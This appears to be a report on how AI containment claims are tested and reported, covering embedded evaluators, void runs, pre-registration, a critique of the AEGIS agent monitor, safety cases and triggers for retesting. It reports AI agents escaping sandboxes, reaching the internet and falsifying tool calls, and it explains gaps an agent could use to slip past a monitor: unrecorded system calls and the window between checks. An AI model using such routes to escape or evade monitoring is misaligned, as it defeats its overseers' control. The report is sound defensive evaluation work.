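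OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the assessors credible partners but argues that they get less than the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman had pledged. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord of 29 September, which is voluntary and weaker than Altman's pledge.

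In AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories ask that evaluators keep full editorial control, disclose the nature of their access, accept no payment that depends on their findings, and have no other significant business with the company. Accenture does not appear to meet the last condition, because it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*).

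Legislators have also taken up the question, with a requirement in Illinois' SB 315 that companies be audited and a registry in California that helps buyers find AI auditors. Neither helps much if the auditor sees only what the company selects.

### Terms for the company's checker

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators should try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. This suits containment, where the claim already names the attacker, the budget and the forbidden effect. For the company's egress claim, the terms might be:

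| What the checker receives | Why |
|---|---|
| All run records, with the rule used to select any subset | METR's first 285 transcripts covered only about 30% of the activity |
| A copy of the cluster to attack | Old records can't reveal an untested route |
| Permission to install its own detectors | The company's logs may share the fault under test |
| Private conversations with the staff who built and tested the boundary | They know which settings changed and which alarms they ignored |
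| Time to return with further requests | METR found the falsified tool calls on its third visit |
| The right to publish its scope, its findings and what it could not check | Readers otherwise can't tell a narrow check from a broad one |

Staff will speak freely only if they know what they may disclose. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees over the handling of sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Before the work begins, the company being checked should give its staff written permission to talk to the checker.

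### Cost, secrecy and payment

Outside checks are expensive. METR used about $400,000 worth of model credits in six days, and The Decoder reports METR's estimate that fully investigating an incident's causes could take weeks or months. A small company can't afford that for every software update.

Checking a sample of the runs takes less work, but it reliably catches only common errors. If the company scored 5% of its 300 runs wrongly, a checker who re-examines 59 of them at random has at least a 95% chance of finding a mistake. If the company overlooked a single breach, the same sample has only about a 20% chance (59 in 300) of including it, and one breach is enough to refute the claim. The checker should therefore rescore every run by script, which is quick, and save human time for a fresh attack on the most doubtful routes. Between outside checks, the company can follow OpenAI's advice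 to have its own AI attackers test continuously whether key protections still hold.

A company may reasonably want to keep some details secret, because a detailed account of a weakness helps attackers and the records may contain trade secrets. Common Criteria laboratories deal with this by reading source code in confidence, but readers then can't reproduce the result. OpenAI, for instance, redacted METR's method for estimating how much agent activity was missing from the transcripts, so outsiders can't check the 3–4% figure. A company can reasonably withhold the steps of a working attack until it has repaired the flaw, but it has much less reason to withhold whether the attack succeeded.

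An evaluator paid by the company it tests has an incentive to please it, but few others will pay for a test of one company's cluster. A fixed fee, due whatever the result, removes the most direct pressure, but the evaluator may still hope to be hired again. The company can reduce that influence by rotating evaluators or letting a customer or insurer choose them. METR's experience suggests that some pressure will remain even then, since an evaluator who depends on voluntary access can lose it.

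### When evaluators share a fault

Hiring several evaluators does not help if they all rent the same test environment. The faulty setup at Irregular affected Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, so three apparently separate sets of results shared a weakness. The company should ask each evaluator whose infrastructure it uses, and arrange for at least one test to run on a platform that shares no components with the others.

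Some faults will still be found only after the report is published. SC Media's commentary proposes a contract clause for such cases. If an evaluator discovers a serious defect in its environment, the customer can require it to check which past runs used the affected configuration and share the result. Large AI developers may get this information through their close relationships with evaluators, but smaller customers probably need the clause.

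The right is useful only if the evaluator can exercise it for the customer. Logs expire, and the team that ran the test may not know which version of the environment it used. The company should therefore require its evaluator to keep the dated record of each run's environment and network policy for as long as anyone relies on the containment claim. If someone later discovers a defect that affects some of the runs, the evaluator can withdraw them and recalculate the limit from the rest.

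## What should the report contain, including failures and void runs?

"Negative result" has two opposite meanings in containment testing. It can mean a null result, where the attacks' failure supports the containment claim, or an adverse result, where the defence's failure counts against it. Authors have reasons to leave out both. A null result looks uninformative, and a hired attack team with nothing else to show may seem to have done poor work. An adverse result is very informative, but it harms whoever built the defence.

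Researchers who study attacks have more reason to publish the defences they broke, and companies have more reason to publish the attacks they stopped, so the results that go missing depend on who writes the report. Selective reporting can badly distort a field, as happened in psychology. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) describes a 2015 project that repeated published psychology experiments. Of the original studies, 97% had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repetitions did.

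### Zero contacts in 14 runs, and one run unmeasured

In *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes*, Moutesidis (2026) mainly tested whether adding a verification stage improves an AI agent's reports of security flaws in deliberately vulnerable training applications. This was not a containment test, but Moutesidis also put an off-limits decoy machine on the network and published a ledger of safety incidents, including any contact with the decoy.

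The study began with an exploratory pilot of 15 runs. Its first write-up claimed that the agent made no contact with the decoy in "15 of 15 runs", but one of those runs had no instrument to detect a contact. The ledger now lists 0 contacts in 14 measured runs and marks the other run as unmeasured. The later studies measured every run and found no contacts in 20 confirmatory runs or in 40 more that compared four versions of the system.

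The correction matters because the unmeasured run was the first with the full system and the only pilot run of that version to start without saved state. Later pilot runs inherited state from it.

The ledger also lists contacts that the decoy could not detect. In most of the confirmatory runs, the agent's web crawler followed a link to a public code-hosting page, and every confirmatory run sent one name lookup outside. The agent therefore regularly reached the internet without contacting the decoy, and Moutesidis warns that the count of decoy contacts is not a general containment guarantee. In two confirmatory runs, the agent changed every row of a database table when it meant to change one. The damage stayed inside a container that Moutesidis rebuilt before each run.

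Even this ledger omits a query to a public register of web certificates, which appears in the study's list of deviations. It also records no deliberate contact to confirm that the decoy worked. Nobody told the agent to reach the decoy, so the zeros are evidence of how the agent behaved, not of whether a boundary would have stopped it.

### What to report, and why

The table shows a report for the company with the customer-records agent. The results are invented.

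| Item | The company's entry | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | No workload data reach an address outside the cluster, by any protocol or intermediary; attacks through staff or shared hardware excluded | "Sandboxed" could mean almost anything |
| Threat model | The agent's own model, told to get data out and given a full description of the cluster | A weak or ill-informed attacker can fail against a weak boundary |
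| Configuration and versions | Version 3 of the cluster, with the version of every component, including the software that creates pods | The result may not hold after an update |
| Scenarios attempted or dropped | Nine on seven routes and one open scenario; another dropped because the attacker refused it | A dropped scenario may hide the weakest route |
| Runs and budgets | 30 valid runs per scenario, with up to 3 million tokens each; median use 2.1 million | A large budget means little if the attacker gave up early |
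| Outcome per scenario | No breach in 30 runs, for each of the ten | "0 in 300" suggests more testing of each route than took place |
| Void runs | 9, including 7 in one scenario; all repeated | A cluster of void runs may mean that the attack broke the equipment |
| Repairs during testing | Two, after four breaches of earlier versions | The final score describes only the last version |
| Controls | Nine scripted attacks succeeded with the relevant defence removed, before and after the campaign; the open scenario has no script | A blocked attack proves little if it never worked |
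| Useful work lost | 57 of 60 ordinary tasks completed, against 60 without the defences | Unplugging the cluster would also stop every attack |
| Conflicts of interest | Company staff built the boundary and ran the attacks; an outside checker received a fixed fee | Readers can see who gained from each borderline decision |
| Date | 1–26 March; the claim lapses when a listed component changes | New attackers and new software make results obsolete |

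The row for dropped scenarios is easy to leave out because those scenarios produced no data. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) shows how to fill it in. The project tests the checks that AI-written code must pass before it joins a larger program. The team first told autonomous agents to deceive those checks, but the agents' safety training made them refuse or stop, so the team switched to a fixed catalogue of planted defects. The paper reports the abandoned design and acknowledges that a catalogue can't contain attacks nobody thought of. If it had described only the catalogue, readers would have assumed that was the original plan.

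When a system changes during a long study, the report should say which version each experiment used. Yan and colleagues' paper on Amazon's sandboxes includes a table of which protections each experiment used and which are now standard. They also disclose that the version used in their large training campaigns could report a failed command as successful, and that their records don't show how often it did. They list 41 operational problems but say that the list is "not a complete failure census". Without that caveat, a reader might take 41 as the total.

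The report should show how much useful work was lost beside the attack results, as Singh and Srinivasa do, because either figure can look good alone. In CyberScoop's *Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations put cybersecurity products through rigors*, the manager of MITRE's tests of security products said that some products detected 100% of the attacks but had a false-positive rate of 90%.

### Accounting for void runs

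A reader should be able to account for every run that the testers scheduled:

scheduled = no breach + breach + held for a person + void + never started

Software can break this sum by accident. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes a report that calculated its pass rate only from checks that produced a result, so missing checks disappeared from the total. If 300 checks should run but only 240 report, and all 240 pass, such a report shows a 100% pass rate. In the same project, an audit stopped running without registering a failure.

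The company started 309 runs, of which nine were void. It repeated those nine, but it should still report them, along with the range of possible breach rates. The rate would be 0% if every void run had been clean, and 9/309, or 2.9%, if every one had included a breach. For Moutesidis's pilot, the range is 0% to 6.7%, because one run in 15 was unmeasured.

Testers need to define what makes a run void before they see any results, or they will be tempted to void runs with embarrassing results. Moutesidis allowed only two reasons for excluding a confirmatory run: a supporting service was unreachable at launch, or the agent's software stopped before its first stage had returned a run number. Any replacement run would go at the end of the schedule. No run met either condition.

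A run isn't void if the attacker may have disabled the logging. The company should count it as unresolved until somebody finds the cause. If the marked record got outside, the run is a breach even if other equipment failed.

A run can be void for one purpose and valid for another. Moutesidis's unmeasured run provides no evidence about contacts with the decoy, but it still provides evidence about the agent's findings.

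Sometimes a whole set of results is void. *FDE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that set up software, compares what an agent builds with hidden values. An audit found 58 of the 61 values written out in the early task descriptions, and a program that copied the text could solve the pilot tasks. The benchmark's developers voided the pilot scores and explained why. One model's failure also looked unfair because it matched a defect in a task's description, but they were also right to keep it in the main results with a note.

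### A breach, a repair and a clean rerun

Testing should lead to repairs, and repairs make the results harder to report. Here is the history behind the company's clean campaign in March:

| Stage | Configuration | Valid runs | Breaches | Void runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First campaign, all ten scenarios | Version 1 | 120 | 3, all through name lookup | 6 |
| Replays of the three successful attacks | Version 2, with a filter on lookups | 3 | 0 | 0 |
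| New variants by a tester who did not build the filter | Version 2 | 6 | 1, through name lookup | 0 |
| Full campaign, all ten scenarios | Version 3, with no lookups forwarded outside | 300 | 0 | 9 |

"No breaches in 300 runs" is true of version 3 but leaves out important facts about the earlier versions. Customers whose records were on version 1 need to know that data could have left, so that someone can search the old logs. The failure of the first repair also shows that the company misunderstood its lookup service, which is a reason to examine that route more closely. And a company that repairs and retests until nothing gets through will always finish with a clean score.

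Pooling all the runs would be misleading too. Four breaches in 429 runs is 0.9%, but no version of the cluster had that breach rate. The company should report each version's result separately.

Replaying the original attack is necessary after a repair, but it doesn't show whether the repair covers the whole weakness. In the company's history, the filter stopped all three replays and then failed against a variant. For one class of attack, the *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* team had an outside reviewer contribute two new variants after a first fix.

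Security companies advertise scores earned after they have changed their products' settings. Sophos announced that it had detected 100% of the attacks in MITRE's 2025 evaluation, and disclosed in a footnote, which many readers will miss, that the figure came from the "Configuration Change" run. Forrester's *Don’t Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* explains how this worked in the previous round. After the first detection tests, vendors had a day to change their settings, for example by adding detection rules, and could then take a retest. A perfect retest score shows that a vendor can adjust its product to attacks it has just seen. Customers also need the first score, because real attackers don't give vendors a day to adjust.

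*What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?* (2026) has a better format. Its table of checks records each check's original outcome and puts any later fix in a separate column. One check found that a sandbox had inherited an access credential from the software that controlled it. The researchers fixed this before the main experiment and found that no command had read the credential in the meantime, but the table still lists the result as "FAIL". Readers can therefore see that the check caught a fault in the first version of the sandbox.

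### Fixing the plan in advance

Pre-registration means committing to the methods and analysis before collecting data. Moutesidis's pilot shows why it helps. The pilot compared five versions of the system, with three runs each, and its write-up emphasised that every run of the full system had scored above every run without the verifier. If all five versions were equally good and no scores tied, the chance that one of a given pair would beat the other completely is

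2 × (3! × 3!) / 6! = 1/10

Five versions make ten pairs, so chance alone would produce about one such result, and the pilot had one. Moutesidis therefore fixed the main comparison, the statistical test and the exclusion rule before the confirmatory study.

For a containment test, the plan should include the scenarios, the number of runs, the rule for void runs and the definition of a breach. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for reporting AI evaluations, covers whether outsiders can verify that the plan came first and whether the plan set the criteria for including and excluding tasks. Moutesidis froze the plan in a dated document and kept it with the study's records, so readers have to trust the date. The company can let readers check that the plan came first, without revealing its scenarios to the people who built the boundary, by publishing a cryptographic hash of the plan before the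 test and releasing the plan afterward. The hash is a short fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone edited the file.

A dishonest tester could run many attacks privately and then register only those that failed. Vaccaro would require researchers to disclose their pilot work, including how many versions they tried. This leaves a record that someone can check later, though researchers could still lie.

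The more serious drawback is that a rigid plan could keep good attackers from following unexpected leads and force them to use their remaining runs on attacks they no longer believe in. Vaccaro suggests registering the decision rules for later stages in advance and labelling any unplanned work as exploratory. For instance, the company could register a rule that if an attacker gets past gVisor, the next 30 runs will start behind it.

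Unlike an exploratory finding in psychology, a confirmed breach counts in full even if nobody planned the attack, because it refutes the claim that containment holds. Pre-registration is needed only for null results and success rates, where testers could otherwise choose which runs to count. The company should therefore let its attackers explore freely and should report every breach they find, but it should calculate its upper limits only from the planned runs.

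A fixed plan can also delay repairs. Before the fourth confirmatory run, Moutesidis noticed that the system was copying lab passwords or similar secrets into its records, but left the fault unrepaired until the study ended so that every run used the same version. That was acceptable because the test accounts were disposable. A company that finds a hole in a cluster with real customers should repair it immediately and start a new count.

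Changes during a study are acceptable if the report discloses them. After the agent made two database errors, Moutesidis added the same warning to both groups' instructions from run 12 onwards, then checked that the main result held before and after the change.

### What the company may withhold

The company can reasonably withhold the steps of a working attack, raw logs that contain secrets, and scenarios it wants to reuse. Marchand and colleagues published the tasks of their escape benchmark but kept a separate test set private. Moutesidis withholds the raw records of each run but describes, in general terms, six failures in the system and its evaluation tools.

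The report should say whether there were any failures and how many. Customers need the number to decide whether to trust the cluster with their data. Publishing it does tell attackers that there is something to find, but most of them will assume that anyway. If the test set is private, the company should still say how many scenarios it contains, which routes they cover and how many succeeded, and let its outside checker see the rest.

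Publishing results for each scenario can help attackers, because a breach listed under "name lookup" shows them where to look. Until the repair is in place, the company can report that one scenario out of ten was breached without saying which, and give a date for naming it. Without a date, the omission can easily become permanent.

### Rewriting the summary

Most people will read only the summary. The company's marketing department might write:

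> More than 300 attacks by advanced AI have confirmed that our agent cannot escape its sandbox.

An accurate version is longer:

> In March, the agent's own model failed to get a marked record out of version 3 of our cluster in 300 valid runs. We had 30 valid runs on each of ten scenarios, with up to 3 million tokens per run. Before these runs, we repaired a fault that had let records out of two earlier versions.

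The count in the marketing sentence is "more than 300" only because it includes the nine void runs. The sentence also uses "cannot" without specifying the attacker or the budget. If the accurate sentence is too long for the space, the company should omit the token limit before it omits the repair. Readers who care about budgets will look them up in the full report, but readers who have never heard of the fault won't know to ask about it.

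## How far is a successful demonstration from a security guarantee?

The company with the customer-records agent can now say accurately that its attacker failed to get a record out in 300 runs. Its customers would rather hear that their records will stay inside, but no test can establish that, however many runs it includes.

### Why observation can only count against security

A breach shows that a system is insecure, but no observation shows that a system is secure, as Herley (2016) points out in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*. If nobody has broken in, the system may be secure, or the break-in may not have happened yet. Herley used a password of six lower-case letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. This doesn't prove that the password was safe, but it doesn't support the usual warnings about short passwords either.

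No evidence can refute the claim that a control is necessary for security. Suppose an engineer says that no cluster is secure without gVisor. Refuting this would require a secure cluster that doesn't use gVisor, but nobody can observe that a cluster is secure. Even if a cluster has run without gVisor for ten years, an attacker might break into it tomorrow. By contrast, one successful attack on a cluster that uses gVisor would refute the claim that gVisor is enough by itself.

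Evidence can therefore justify adding a control but never removing one, which Herley compares to a ratchet. Defences accumulate, nobody has a systematic way to rank them, and they can even become incompatible. For example, one team might insist that an agent have no network connection, and another that an outside monitor approve its every action, which requires a connection. Either measure might be sufficient against some attack, but no design can satisfy a company that treats both as necessary.

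Herley and van Oorschot (2017), in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, extend the argument to claims that a measure "improves security". Their example is the claim that a 128-bit key is more secure than a 64-bit key. If "more secure" just means "longer", the claim is true by definition but uninformative about attacks. A longer key doesn't stop an attacker who steals it. The claim becomes informative only with an assumption about real attackers, for example that they guess keys and can try all the short ones. Herley and van Oorschot complain that much standard advice has never been tested this way. For decades, experts assumed that requiring digits and symbols would push people towards random-looking passwords, but when researchers measured the effect, they didn't find it.

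The company's containment claim avoids part of this problem because it specifies an attacker, a budget, a configuration and a time limit, whereas Herley's argument concerns harm at some unspecified time in the future. The company can test the claim "gVisor is necessary to stop this attack on version 3" by removing gVisor and running the attack. If the attack still fails, the claim is false. The company can use such ablations to rank its controls by the tested routes each one closes, but a control with no visible effect may still stop an attack outside the suite.

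But customers want to know about attacks and dates outside those limits. To extend the limited claim that far, the company needs further assumptions, and a demonstration can look most convincing when nobody has written those assumptions down.

### An audit of AEGIS

AEGIS, the monitoring system for AI agents on research clusters, is a useful case because Li and colleagues report enough detail for a reader to check each claim. A probe on each node records six kinds of system call. By default, it sends a signed summary every second to a central verifier, which compares the agent's actions with a profile of what its task allows. Depending on how serious the violation is, AEGIS can slow the job, revoke its access to files, suspend it, or end it and cancel its credentials.

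| Claim | Evidence | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| AEGIS detects all four attack types | 3 detections in 3 trials of each, on one node | A detection rate of at least 37% for each attack |
| Detection takes about half a second | Attacks started halfway through a one-second interval | Detection at the next check |
| AEGIS acts before large amounts of data leave | Typical attacks sent 50 to 519 bytes before detection | Nothing about large transfers |
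| AEGIS contains the hijacked agent | No measurement of how long the stop takes | Nothing about when the attack ends |
| Its checks complement each other | Removing one check loses exactly the matching attack | Each check catches the attack it was built for |
| It raises no false alarms | 0 alerts in 42 harmless actions, in a harness | Fewer than 7% of actions, if they are independent |
| It costs little to run | The verifier used under 0.055% of processor time | The cost of the verifier, but not of the probe |

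The 37% comes from the same calculation as the limits for clean runs (0.37³ ≈ 5%). Pooling all 12 trials raises the lower bound to 78%, but only for the average of the four attacks. Repeating the same scripts would improve both figures but add little information, so testing variants of the attacks would be more useful.

Li and colleagues describe their rules as evasion-resistant because disguising a forbidden action doesn't make it permitted. This is true of actions that the probe records, but Linux has several hundred system calls, and a tester should check whether an agent can read or send data through ones that the probe doesn't record.

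It is also unclear whether a default installation would detect all four attacks. In the harness, AEGIS caught one of them only with an optional layer that is off by default. On the real node, other rules seem to have caught the same type of attack, but Li and colleagues don't say whether the layer was on.

The latency figure mostly reflects when the attacks began. If AEGIS checks every *T* seconds and an attack starts *s* seconds after the last check, then

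detection time = *T* − *s* + processing time

With *T* at 1,000 milliseconds and *s* at 500, detection must take at least 500 milliseconds. The reported medians run from 500.13 to 500.27 milliseconds, so the experiment measured a processing time of only 0.13 to 0.27 milliseconds. Other settings follow the same pattern, with medians of 50.2 milliseconds for a 100-millisecond interval and 5 seconds for a 10-second one. Li and colleagues explain the cause themselves, but they didn't test an attack that starts just after a check, which would run for almost a full second with a one-second interval.

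A one-gigabit-per-second link can carry 125 megabytes in one second, about 240,000 times what the largest test attack sent. AEGIS can limit how much data an agent sends, but the verifier compares the total with the limit only when the next summary arrives. A tester could measure how much an agent can send between checks by starting right after one and sending as fast as the link allows.

Even then, the result would cover only the time to notice the attack and decide on a response. On the real node, Li and colleagues ran the probe, the collector that gathers its records, and the verifier. They don't report how long Slurm takes to receive the order and end the job, which could take longer than the detection on a busy cluster. Some responses also wouldn't stop the data, because slowing a job or revoking its access to files leaves its network connection open. Li and colleagues don't report which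 response each attack triggered.

The test of harmless work has a similar gap. Its 42 actions came from six workflows, and actions within a workflow are hardly independent. Treating each workflow as one observation gives an upper limit of 39% on the share of workflows that would raise an alert. Even the 7% limit from counting actions separately would allow up to about 70 false alarms in 1,000 actions, and each could interrupt somebody's job.

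Li and colleagues are open about most of these limits. They say that AEGIS is only as good as the profile of permitted actions, that it doesn't prevent the first step of an attack, and that it trusts the kernel, the collector and the scheduler. They keep measurements on real hardware apart from those in the harness, and they note that zero alerts doesn't mean false alarms are impossible. They also recognise that the response window depends on how long the stop takes as well as on the interval. But they never timed the stop, so their evaluation can't support their conclusion that the trade-off is favourable at one second.

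### The weakest-link rule

A reader now has a mixture of stronger and weaker evidence about AEGIS and needs some way to combine it. Singh and colleagues propose a deliberately cautious rule. Reviewers list every kind of evidence that the claim can't do without, grade each one as strong, moderate, weak or absent, and give the claim the lowest grade on the list:

grade of claim = min(grades of all necessary evidence)

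If the reviewers can't tell how good a piece of evidence is, they treat it as absent. Averaging across kinds of evidence would let excellent evidence of one kind hide the lack of another. In one of Singh and colleagues' examples, a detector performs well on a test model of a water plant, with strong evidence on observability and containment. The claim that it would protect a different plant is still weak, because nobody has shown that the attacks or the results carry over.

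The table below shows how the rule might apply to the claim that AEGIS contains hijacked agents on a working cluster of many machines. The rows and grades are a judgement based on the published results, and Singh and colleagues did not assess AEGIS.

| Necessary evidence | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | Moderate | A real probe and verifier, but only six kinds of system call |
| Reproducibility | Moderate | Released code, but no independent repetition |
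| Timing | Weak | One starting point within the interval |
| Network realism | Weak | One node |
| Attacks | Weak | Four fixed scripts that send little data |
| Containment | Absent | No record of AEGIS stopping an attack |

The claim as a whole is therefore unsupported. A more generous reviewer might grade containment as weak because the software for it exists, which would make the whole claim weak. Another hundred detection trials wouldn't raise the grade in either case. Under the rule, Li and colleagues should first time the stop and then improve the three weak rows together, since any one of them would keep the whole claim weak. A narrower claim, that AEGIS detects these four attacks at its next check on the tested node, doesn't depend on the rows on networks and containment and could reasonably earn a moderate grade.

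A claim with one weak row gets the same grade as a claim with five, so the grades should not be read as probabilities. Singh and colleagues warn that even strong grades in every row would not prove the claim. A claim's grade also depends on which rows the reviewers consider necessary. Singh and colleagues require reviewers to derive the list from the threat model and don't allow them to drop a row because its grade is inconvenient.

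Singh and colleagues defend applying the rule to layered defences, in which one layer is supposed to make up for another. They argue that an extra layer changes the claim and needs its own evidence, including evidence that it doesn't share a fault with the first. In their example, a robot's software stop command waits in the same blocked queue as its other commands, so it gives no independent protection. AEGIS sends its stop orders through Slurm, so a tester should find out what happens when Slurm is overloaded.

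### What a proof adds

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input at once, which no series of test runs can do. The best-known example in operating systems is seL4, a very small kernel. It has about 8,700 lines of code and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024). The proof established, among other things, that the kernel keeps data confidential under a stated policy.

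Four years after the confidentiality proof, researchers showed that an attack called Spectre violated the guarantee. To save time, a modern processor predicts which instructions a program will need next and starts on them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the work, but this leaves small differences in timing that an attacker can use to infer secrets. The proof's logic was sound, but its definition of confidentiality left out how long operations take, although Lampson had described leaks through a machine's speed in 1973.

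Extending the proof to cover timing is hard. Böhme explains that the developers could rule out the guesses that Spectre exploits and, separately, the differences in memory access that a related attack, Meltdown, exploits. But processors have many other shortcuts whose timing can depend on a secret. To recover the full guarantee, the developers would need to define each one precisely, including those that future processors introduce.

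A proof has the form "if these assumptions hold, this model of the system has this property". Some cryptographers argue that only a proof can show a scheme to be secure, since no experiment can show that an attack is impossible. Herley and van Oorschot agree about experiments but argue that a proof can't show that an attack on a real system is impossible either. They describe a variant of SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote machines, that had a proof of security. Researchers broke it anyway, because the proof's model left out differences in how real software reported errors, and those differences revealed small pieces of the encrypted messages.

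If a proof wrongly assumes that an attacker can't do something, a successful attack will expose the mistake. But if it wrongly assumes that an attacker *can* do something, Herley observes, no event will ever show the assumption to be false. A company that overestimates attackers in this way may keep paying indefinitely for a defence it doesn't need.

Proofs are still valuable for containment because they can rule out whole classes of faults in a component that every route depends on. But they can't establish that the component is in place. Even if somebody had proved that the outbound guard on Amazon's sandboxes blocks every forbidden packet, six pods would still have reached the internet, because nobody had installed the guard on them. If the company buys a proven component, its testers can spend less effort attacking the component's logic and more testing the proof's assumptions, such as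 the installed version, the settings and the hardware.

Böhme also recommends that after each breach, testers repair the system and then the method that failed to find the fault. For example, after the company's records leaked through name lookup, it should ask how to close that route and then why its review of the egress policy missed it.

### Safety cases

To decide whether the company should put real customer records on the cluster, somebody has to combine the evidence from tests and proofs, state the assumptions and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In industries where failures can kill, engineers often do this in a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Under this definition, some risk can remain, and the conclusion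 applies only to that context.

A short version for the company's cluster might look like this:

| Step in the argument | Support | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The route list includes every way out that matters | Checks against catalogues, an open scenario, an outside reviewer | A route that nobody listed |
| The attacker can't use the tested routes | 30 clean runs per scenario, with positive controls | A breach, or a stronger attacker |
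| The tested cluster matches the one in use | A list of component versions, scripted attacks on the live cluster | An unrecorded update |
| The company would notice a leak and limit it | Timed tests of the monitor and the stop | A leak in a form the monitor doesn't recognise |
| Customers can accept the remaining risk | The sensitivity of the records, the cost of a leak | A customer with more sensitive records |

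The runs support only the second step directly. The first step rests on judgement, and a summary that gives only the number of clean runs would hide this. Writing out the argument lets a critic challenge a particular step and lets the company see which conclusions depend on it.

OpenAI began to move in this direction after its agents broke into Hugging Face. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, should continue only with structured safety documentation. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" for this documentation. It acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because AI systems become complex in new ways at each level of capability.

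The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the guidelines in more detail. Developers should repeatedly use checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) to attack their sandboxes and the surrounding infrastructure. They should also attack every service the model could touch, keep the model's transcripts in storage that nobody can edit, and have a monitor that can pause a run automatically. The guidelines don't cover models in use, inside or outside the company.

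Checkpoints are a sensible choice of attacker because the boundary has to contain the model being trained. But by the end of the run, that model may be more capable than any checkpoint used to test the boundary. The safety case therefore needs either further tests during the run or a reason to think the boundary would also hold against a somewhat more capable model.

In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described attacks by the company's strongest models on rebuilt containment. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI then resumed training with stronger defences. These results are better evidence of a serious test than a clean record would have been, because they show that the attackers could find real weaknesses, but they don't show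 how many remain.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. It concludes from the Hugging Face incident that developers shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and monitors them in most settings where they are used.

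The main doubt about these safety cases is that the developer judges its own. OpenAI builds the boundary, attacks it, writes the argument and decides whether the argument is good enough. An internal advisory group may review the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it. People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and Singh and colleagues warn that paperwork can replace technical validation. The company with the customer-records agent could reduce this risk by paying somebody to write the opposing case and giving them the same access to the records and the right to publish.

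### When a claim expires

Pavlovic and Seidel (2025) write in *Security Science (SecSci)*, "All security claims have a lifetime." Cryptographers replace keys on a schedule for this reason, even if nobody is known to have broken them. The breach of version 1 will always show that records could leave that version of the company's cluster, but the clean result for version 3 becomes weaker evidence of the cluster's safety as attackers improve.

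A fixed review date is easy to administer but can come too late. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers how the company assesses severe risks from its released models and some models it uses internally. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has to reconsider its reports on its most capable models at least every six months. Claude Mythos Preview appeared less than five months after Claude Opus 4.5 and solved every task in SandboxEscapeBench. A boundary that passed a test against Opus 4.5 when that model was released could have been out of date before a six-month review.

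The framework also has triggers that don't depend on the calendar. Blockport reports that OpenAI must revise a report if further training changes the model's abilities or if a new integration increases the risk. The company could adopt a similar list for its cluster:

| Event | Why the old result may not apply | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| A listed component changes | The enforcement path is different | Scripted attacks on all routes; the full campaign if the component enforces the boundary |
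| The agent gets a more capable model | The attacker is stronger | Planted weaknesses first, then the full campaign |
| The agent gets a new tool or connection | There may be a new route | The route list, then scenarios for whatever is new |
| Somebody publishes a flaw in a component | Attackers know more | The affected layer, and the layer behind it |
| An incident reveals an unexpected failure | The threat model missed something | The route that failed, with new variants |
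| Six months pass without any of these | Somebody may have missed a change | The version list and a sample of attacks on every route |

OpenAI has acted on two of these triggers. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways that earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, and improved its monitoring before restoring limited access. In August, OpenAI decided that its Astra models might have a critical level of cyber capability. It required its strictest safeguards for work with them, and much of that work stayed paused until it met the new standard. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes the company as saying it was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run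 while it checked its safeguards on smaller runs. In the Astra case, the change in the attacker alone made the old safeguards inadequate, even where nobody had altered the boundary.

OpenAI has since proposed a general rule that developers must show they have adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to cross an agreed capability threshold, though the proposal leaves open who would enforce it. To set the thresholds, OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

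Perplexity alone would be a poor trigger for a containment test, since a model could become much better at escaping without becoming better at predicting text. The company's planted weaknesses measure that ability more directly. If a new model finds one that the old attacker missed, the company should limit its claim to the old attacker and keep the new model off the cluster until it has repeated the campaign.
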